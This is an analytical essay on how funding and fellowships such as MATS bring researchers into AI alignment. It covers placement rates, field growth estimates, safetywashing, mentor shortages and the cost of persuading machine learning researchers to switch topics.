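By most counts, 75 to 80 percent of fellows stay in the field. In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 49 percent had a job or internship in alignment or related work, 29 percent were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4 percent were working on making AI more capable. MATS later reported that 80 percent of those who finished before 2025 worked in AI safety or security, and that 10 percent had co-founded a safety start-up. Its website now gives 75 percent for everyone who finished before 2026. The figure may have fallen because it includes recent fellows who are still looking for work, or because MATS changed what it counts.

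Fellows can take months to find full-time work on AI safety. MATS reports that 61 percent of the fellows who stayed on after one of the 2024 programmes were doing such work within five months.

*Where do AI safety fellows go?*, by Chris Clay, has the broadest count, based on the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including some in policy and journalism. Roughly 80 percent were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. Clay warns that this figure is approximate because it relied partly on AI tools and quick judgements about what counts as AI safety.

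The missing alumni matter more, since Clay estimates that the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni. Many people don't list a fellowship, and those who have left the field have less reason to. Clay found 218 MATS alumni, while MATS claimed 446, according to a comment on the post. If 80 percent of those 218 are still in the field, the share for all 446 could be anywhere from 39 to 90 percent.

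### Did the fellowships change anyone's direction?

A fellowship could have an 80 percent placement rate without moving anyone into the field, if it chose people who would have entered it anyway. MATS can be very selective, and its applicants have often already started on the subject. For instance, yeedrag had spent a summer at an insurance company doing red teaming, which means trying to make AI systems misbehave, before applying to any of the fellowships.

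Clay found that only 12 percent of fellows had done another AI safety fellowship first, and took this as a sign that most came from outside the usual route. But the others could already have committed to the field through a degree, a student group or their own reading.

The most convincing evidence of a change of direction comes from people who had already built a career in another subject, rather than from computer science students taking their first safety job. The PIBBSS fellowship recruits experienced academics from outside computer science. *Why I funded PIBBSS* gives the example of Gabriel Weil, who has worked on using tort law to make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. PIBBSS says its 2024 fellowship helped several early- and mid-career researchers move into AI safety, and that its more senior fellows produced more complete work. However, a law professor who applies to an AI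 safety fellowship is already interested in the subject, and might have written about AI without the fellowship.

Fellows often believe the programmes mattered. MATS reports that in the 2024 survey, 8 percent said it had made their publications much better, and one credited it with the existence of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. According to an analysis of MATS's selection process, the 123 respondents to a later survey, in 2025, were disproportionately successful alumni, and their opinions about what MATS did for them are no substitute for a controlled estimate. People may also underestimate what they would have achieved anyway.

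Clay called the effect of fellowships on who enters the field the "Golden Egg" of this research and asked others to study it. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found no sign that anyone has. It also notes that programmes sometimes publish different placement rates in different places, which makes even simple comparisons hard.

MATS may now be well placed to test whether its program leads more people to work on alignment. Until 2026, each group of mentors reviewed its own applicants, but in summer 2026 MATS began reviewing applications centrally. If it kept the scores, it could compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, as Myers did with NIH grants, and check after two or three years how many in each group work on alignment.

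Some of the rejected applicants would have gone to Astra or another fellowship instead. The comparison would then measure how much better MATS is than the alternatives and understate the effect of having fellowships at all. This could matter, because more than a fifth of the alumni in Clay's data had done at least two fellowships. MATS could reduce the problem by asking rejected applicants what they did next.

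The cost of each additional researcher depends heavily on how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. At summer 2027 rates, the stipend and compute come to $43,200 per fellow, before housing and staff. If 80 percent of fellows end up in the field, each additional researcher costs $108,000 if 40 percent would have done so anyway, and $432,000 if 70 percent would have.

Even a fellow who would have entered the field anyway might enter it sooner or do better work. Fellowships also help employers find good people. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and found that they trusted a recommendation from a known safety researcher far more than a degree, an interview or a publication. Fellowships produce such recommendations by having fellows and researchers work together for three months. But some interviewees thought three months was too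 short to tell whether someone could work independently, and others wanted four-week trials so that they could assess four or five times as many people.

### How fast is the field growing?

The technical AI safety workforce doubled from about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, grew from 100 to 500. For comparison, Akcigit and colleagues tracked 42,000 AI researchers in the United States alone.

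Some of the growth may come from better counting. The analysis also estimated that non-technical work was growing by about 30 percent a year, which would only slightly more than double it in three years. If that rate is right, the 2022 figure should have been nearly 230, and about a third of the apparent increase came from organisations that the first count missed. The technical figures are more consistent, because the estimated growth of 21 percent a year implies about 340 people in 2022.

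The totals are probably still too low. The list includes only 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and it misses academics who work on safety without calling it that. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI commented that the centre had about 18 full-time equivalents in technical work, not the 10 listed, and that many Chinese groups were missing.

MATS paid for a survey of the whole field in spring 2026, which may settle some of this. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, by a contractor who worked on the survey, describes the difficulties. Some people appear on the staff pages of several organisations, often because they funded those organisations. Some organisations are little more than a website. As AI safety becomes a mainstream concern, more of the work happens at organisations that also do other things.

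Papers are even harder to count than people. MATS's total rose from more than 150 papers to more than 215 during 2026, according to its own announcements, but this reflects the size of one programme. The total for the whole field depends on what counts as an alignment paper, which is why counts of AI companies' safety papers differ so widely.

None of these counts can show what effect the funding had. The field's fastest growth began around 2020, and the release of ChatGPT in 2022 made its concerns seem more urgent to many people who had never heard of the grants. Hazell argues that grantmakers have a strong record of starting organisations and careers that wouldn't otherwise have existed. Grantmakers know these cases well, but they also have an interest in believing that their grants made the difference.

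### Which topics the money attracts people to

Fellowships bring people into the field and also steer them towards particular topics, because fellows usually choose from projects that mentors offer. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) collects the projects from MATS, Pivotal, SPAR and AI Safety Camp and labels each by theme. Garg sees each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn, and singles out mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal workings.

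A list of projects shows what mentors want help with, but not whether funding led them to want it. If a third of mentors study interpretability, about a third of the projects will be about it, whatever the funder prefers. A funder who wants more work on another topic may therefore need to recruit mentors who work on it first.

Interpretability is one of the three largest categories in the 2025 count, and the organisations listed under it have about 120 of the 600 technical staff. That figure is rough because the count puts each organisation in a single category, so the 120 includes Anthropic's entire safety staff, who make up a third of it.

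In May 2026, the researcher Dan Braun complained in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that most safety researchers choose problems that aren't ambitious enough. He blamed jobs and funding, which he thinks reward safer choices, and thanked the people who had taken risks on ambitious research that hadn't worked out. He started listing them but stopped because he felt uncomfortable deciding whom to include without more careful analysis.

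Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that Braun should have praised only the ambitious work he was glad people had tried. Shlegeris was glad about the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work, but he thought interpretability had probably been bad for the field, because the people who went into it could have done something more useful. He also thought its air of ambition had made the research worse, and he wished the researchers had been more careful in their claims or had become more practical sooner. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has become more practical. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now works on problems where it can measure its progress.

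Both could be right, because Braun was talking about what the field rewards and Shlegeris about which ambitious projects deserve rewarding. Still, the popularity of interpretability is some evidence against Braun's view, since an ambitious programme attracted a large share of the field and people found paid work in it. The field may instead fail to reward starting a programme that nobody else has joined.

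The interviews with employers partly support Braun's claim. According to MATS Research, most technical organisations wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing research programme, though MATS Research thinks training people to start new programmes might be more valuable. Braun's claim also fits the NIH's record of renewing fewer grants for scientists who had changed topic. But no one has checked whether ambitious alignment researchers find it harder to get funding than equally able colleagues with safer plans.

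Several funders now explicitly ask for ambitious work. Resolution's grant is one example, and OpenAI says its contribution to the Alignment Project should support speculative ideas that may not fit any lab's plans. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes an individual grantmaker's search for technical work that might still apply to systems far more intelligent than people. If Braun is right about the incentives, such grants should prompt researchers to submit proposals they had been keeping to themselves.

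### Is some safety research really capability research?

Money for safety also gives researchers a reason to relabel capabilities research as safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score based on general tests, then checked how closely these scores correlated with the models' results on safety tests. On many safety tests, including one for truthfulness, more capable models did better. A researcher could therefore make a model more capable and present the higher safety score as progress on safety.

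Ren and colleagues recommend defining safety research by goals that can be measured separately from general capability. A funder who followed this advice would avoid paying for improvements that AI companies were going to make anyway.

A property can matter for safety even if it improves with capability. A medical chatbot that makes fewer false statements will harm fewer patients, whatever the reason for the improvement. But a funder still has to ask whether the improvement would have happened without a grant.

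Also, the correlation is across different models, so two ways of training the same model could still differ in how truthful they make it, and a test that mostly tracks capability might reveal this. Researchers who want to show progress on safety can compare equally capable models.

The hardest cases are methods that improve both alignment and capability. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began largely as alignment research, and it helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted to use. A strict rule against research that raises capability would have excluded it. OpenAI argues that much alignment work has to be closely connected with building and releasing models. Employers told MATS Research something similar about safety work on finished products, where engineers have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following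 instructions.

The study shows that relabelling would be easy, but it doesn't measure how much of it happens. To find out, a funder could ask specialists to read a random sample of the papers it paid for, with the abstracts removed, and judge whether an AI company would have done the work for commercial reasons. Those judgements would be uncertain, but harder for researchers to influence than the label on a proposal.

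### What is in short supply?

Funders and employers now complain more about a lack of people who can use money well than about a lack of money. MATS Research found that organisations were short of senior researchers who could supervise others, even when they had the funding to hire. The organisations therefore hired people who needed little supervision, which left many promising juniors without a job.

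MATS illustrates the difficulty. Its summer 2026 programme needed 100 mentors for 120 fellows. That number of mentors is equal to about a sixth of the 2025 count of technical staff, although some of the mentors work on policy. If that count grew by 21 percent a year, it would add only about 125 people a year. The fellows from one summer programme could fill nearly all of those places, and MATS now runs three programmes a year.

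In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives on problems that no one has taken responsibility for. MATS has also added a track for founders. New organisations create jobs, but each also needs experienced researchers, and may hire them away from groups where they already supervise juniors. Founders therefore relieve the shortage of mentors only if they come from outside the field or their organisations train people.

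Anthropic has begun recruiting senior people through a residency, which cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) added to its list in November. The residency pays established technical leaders to do research for six weeks to six months. They might become supervisors much sooner than a student would, though they would first have to learn the subject. Most other programmes still train researchers, and *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that other roles are more neglected.

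Grantmakers are also scarce. Hazell estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. If they had $1 billion a year to give, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million. Resolution got its answer from Coefficient Giving within six weeks of their first conversation, which suggests that one large grant can take less time than many small ones. A shortage of grantmakers may therefore favour big organisations over unknown researchers.

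Hiring more grantmakers would help only if there were more good projects to find. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that a lack of staff had held back its grantmaking. But he said that when his team looked for projects it had been missing, it was surprised to find few excellent ones ready to fund.

AI may change which kinds of people are hard to hire. Employers told MATS Research that senior engineers get more out of AI tools than juniors do, because they notice when the code is badly designed. The employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people with the judgement to choose good problems. Fellowships that teach people to run experiments quickly could be training them for jobs that are disappearing, unless the fellows also learn to choose which experiments to run.

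## Do the findings from other sciences hold for machine learning researchers?

Machine learning researchers are probably easier to move to a neighbouring topic than biomedical scientists, because their skills and equipment suit many topics. But they are harder to attract away from well-paid industry jobs. Nobody seems to have repeated Myers's study of NIH calls with machine learning researchers, so we can't estimate how much either difference changes the funding needed to move them.

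### Comparing the two fields

| Part of the choice | Machine learning compared with biomedicine | Effect on moving | What studies have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between topics | Many topics share the same models, code and methods | Easier | Changes of topic, but not their price |
| Equipment | The same GPUs work for most topics | Easier, unless a topic needs a huge cluster | Academics' hardware |
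| Speed of publication | Large conferences take place several times a year | Easier, because a failed attempt costs less time | Little that bears on choice of topic |
| Outside pay | Companies pay far more than universities | Harder | Pay gaps and job moves |
| Dependence on grants | Companies employ many researchers, who don't need grants | Harder | Funders that papers acknowledge |
| Credit | Conferences take up new topics quickly | Easier for fashionable topics, harder for others | Accepted papers and citations |

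A biologist who changes topic may need new animals and instruments, but a machine learning researcher can often keep the same computers, code and even chatbot when switching from making the chatbot more accurate to studying what causes its deceptive answers.

Changing topic may still slow a career. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, studied 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers. Those who switched topics often in their first 12 years published less over their careers, while those who switched often later published more. At every stage, frequent switchers had fewer citations per paper. Data from computer science led to similar conclusions.

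Scientists also switch topics more often than earlier generations did, mainly because they work on several topics at once. So a funder may find it easier to persuade a machine learning researcher to add alignment to their other work than to give that work up.

### The turn to language models

Machine learning researchers can change direction quickly. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers with "language model" among their keywords at five leading conferences. There were fewer than 340 a year until 2022 and 3,720 in 2025. The conferences also grew, but the share of papers with this keyword still rose from under 4 percent to 19 percent. Keywords miss many relevant papers. *LLLMs* (2025), which instead used a language model to classify papers, found that 75 percent of Association for Computational Linguistics papers involved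 large language models by late 2024.

Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023), in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, found that half of the first authors on language model papers in 2023 had never written a paper on language processing before. Of these newcomers, 57 percent had published in another field, which is about 28 percent of all first authors.

Most newcomers to language model research had probably not moved far from their earlier topics. They wrote more about image models and applications, while people with a background in language processing wrote more about interpretability and reasoning. A security researcher who starts looking for security flaws in language models, for example, may still be working on the same topic with a new tool.

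Established natural language processing (NLP) researchers changed where they published more than what they studied. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, followed 4,181 of them and found that the share of their papers at general machine learning conferences rose by 8.6 percentage points after 2020. More than half of the rise came from sending papers on the same broad subjects to different conferences. But when Jurgens divided research into 50 narrower topics, the researchers who moved away from NLP conferences had also changed topic more than those who stayed.

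Credit may explain some of this, since papers at the general conferences received 75 to 118 percent more citations than similar papers at language conferences. Language models also offered jobs and a powerful new tool. *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024) shows that language model papers increased sharply after ChatGPT's release, while other machine learning papers increased only modestly. So researchers will move quickly when a topic offers credit, jobs and a new tool together, but this is little evidence of how they would respond to a grant alone.

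Safety research has grown quickly too. Silva (2026) found in *Whose Safety?* that it rose from 0.5 percent of accepted papers at ten conferences in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4 percent in 2025 (about 1,290). One estimate that about 600 people worked on technical AI safety in 2025 probably missed many of the people who wrote these papers. A language model classified the papers by their titles and abstracts, so some of the growth could come from researchers describing similar work as safety research. The category also includes work on preventing misuse.

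### How many researchers want to work on safety?

Most AI researchers want more safety research, but far fewer seem to want to do it themselves. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Of those asked, 70 percent thought society should give safety research a higher priority, up from 49 percent in 2016. More than half thought the risk of advanced AI doing exactly what people ask for, instead of what they want, was a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

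Few AI researchers name alignment as their greatest worry about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 survey that asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 percent, while 4 percent named alignment and control and 3 percent named existential risk. But people can consider a problem important without worrying about it most. In a survey of 111 AI experts, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

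The most direct evidence of willingness to switch comes from Vael Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers in early 2022. Shermohammed and Gates (2023), in *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, report that 13 of the 55 who discussed working on alignment (24 percent) were potentially interested. Gates was less likely to raise the subject with people who rejected the arguments for it, so the true share was probably lower.

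Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or need incentives or a more specific research question. Others had different interests and skills, or wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems. Such examples are much easier to find now than in 2022.

The interviews may have changed some minds. Five or six months later, 51 percent of participants said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. There was no comparison group, but conversations cost much less than grants, so they could be worthwhile even if they rarely work. They might work best with newcomers, since *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* found that researchers with five years' experience or less were more sympathetic to alignment research.

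### What might it cost to move 100 researchers?

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that:

- every recruit would otherwise have worked on something else, and now works on alignment full time
- universities go on paying the academics' salaries, so the funder pays only for the extra research money that persuades them to switch
- an academic with a low switching cost needs $100,000 a year, roughly enough for a student and some compute
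- an academic with a high switching cost needs $1 million a year, the figure in Myers's draft for a short move in biomedicine
- frontier lab staff earn $1 million a year, including shares, and leave for a nonprofit that the funder supports
- lab staff with a low switching cost care about alignment and accept $400,000, while those with a high one want $1.2 million to make up for the colleagues and compute they lose
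- each recruit from a lab also needs $100,000 a year for research costs
- hiring 100 people doesn't raise anyone's price.

| Yearly cost of 100 researchers | Low switching cost | High switching cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Academics | $10 million | $100 million |
| Frontier lab staff | $50 million | $130 million |

If half of the recruits would have worked on alignment anyway, the funder must pay for 200 people to add 100, and every figure doubles. Lab staff could also join an alignment team at their own company, in which case the company would give up their other work and the funder wouldn't pay for the move.

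The tenfold range for academics comes entirely from not knowing their switching cost. A funder could narrow it by randomly offering several hundred academics in nearby fields grants of different sizes for alignment work. Comparing how many accepted at each size would give the first good estimate of how much grant money it takes for machine learning researchers to switch topics.

### Does more money only raise pay?

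The calculation probably understates the cost, because large-scale hiring can raise everyone's pay. Goolsbee (1998) pointed out in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that most research spending goes on salaries and that the number of scientists responds little to pay. Government spending therefore raised scientists' wages significantly, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

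In an invented example, 600 alignment researchers earn $300,000 each, and funders increase the total salary budget from $180 million to $270 million. If salaries stayed the same, the money would add 300 researchers. But if salaries must rise by 1 percent for each 1 percent increase in the number of researchers, both rise by about 22 percent, and the field gains only 135 people. Each additional researcher costs about $670,000 in new spending, because nearly half of the increase goes to raises for existing researchers.

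Alignment may do better than this because it is much smaller than machine learning as a whole. Goolsbee was writing about a country's supply of scientists, which takes years of training to increase, whereas an alignment group can recruit people who already know most of what they need. Such recruiting won't add many experienced alignment supervisors, so offering supervisors more money will mostly raise their pay or move them between organisations, at least for the first few years.

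Higher pay also affects employers that don't receive the funding. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* quotes Goolsbee's example of computer manufacturers, who have to pay electrical engineers more when the government funds research that needs them. Similarly, a wealthy alignment nonprofit could make it harder for universities to keep their staff. Its effect on pay across machine learning would be small, since AI companies spend far more on hiring.

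Raises can still be useful if they persuade more students to enter the field. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, asked whether governments should pay to train more scientists or pay for more research. In alignment, fellowships pay for training and grants pay for research. A funder that expands only its grants will push up pay, but it will train people who can't find jobs if it expands only its fellowships.

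### When money can buy research from AI

AI models now do a growing share of research. A funder can buy more model usage for a topic, usually at the same price, without persuading anyone to leave another topic. This mostly removes the problems of switching costs and rising salaries for work that models can do alone.

Resolution, the alignment organisation that plans to use AI for part of its research, argues that the best models can now make real progress on theory, and that theory offers more ways to check whether a result is right than do experiments that aim for a higher score on some measure.

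People may then become the bottleneck. Suppose choosing a question and checking the answer take a fifth of the time a researcher spends on a project, and AI does everything else almost instantly. The researcher could complete five times as many projects, but spending more on AI wouldn't increase that number. Hiring a second person with equally good judgement would double it. Demand for such people would therefore rise, and so would their pay. If AI could also do the checking, the limit would disappear, but funders would have to trust AI systems to judge whether research on controlling AI systems was sound.

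AI might also make it easier for people to change topic, by teaching them an unfamiliar subject or writing code they couldn't write themselves. There is little sign of this in American grant proposals so far. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much language models had contributed to proposals to the NSF and NIH from 2023 to 2025. Proposals with more AI involvement differed no more from the investigator's other recent proposals than those with less. But this comparison covers only people who had applied to the same agency in the previous two years, and using AI to write a proposal is different from using it to learn a new field.

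Rapid progress in AI weakens the case for long training programmes. A PhD student who starts now may finish after AI has taken over much of the work they were training for, whereas a researcher from a nearby topic can contribute within months.

### Lessons for funders

Funders should look first for people who already work close to alignment, since similarity to past work mattered more than money to the scientists Myers studied. Machine learning has many such people, judging by the language model papers surveyed in *LLLMs*, about a third of which dealt with the models' limitations. The researchers Gates interviewed wanted specific problems they could solve with their existing skills, so a call for proposals should describe problems of that kind. It also has to ask applicants how the proposed work would differ from their last few papers, because people this close to the topic can easily relabel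 what they already do.

A funder who wants to attract researchers whose work is further from alignment should design the programme for them, as ARPA-E seems to have done in the energy research that Popp and colleagues studied. Newcomers need mentors as well as money, since papers far from their authors' earlier work tend to have less impact. A grant could pay an experienced alignment researcher to mentor a new group one day a week. Jurgens found that PhD students whose advisers published mainly at language conferences were much more likely to begin their own careers there, so recruiting one supervisor to alignment may also bring in several students. Compute is worth adding when a project needs it, but the CSET survey suggests more researchers would rather hire people.

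The money also has to last long enough for people to build a career on the topic, or they may leave it, as the winners of targeted NIH grants did. A funder could offer five years of support, decide on renewal a year before the money runs out, and choose reviewers who value work on the new topic. It could also pay for permanent posts for the best people. Tying these posts to alignment in general would be safer than tying them to a particular project or method, because AI may change which research needs people.
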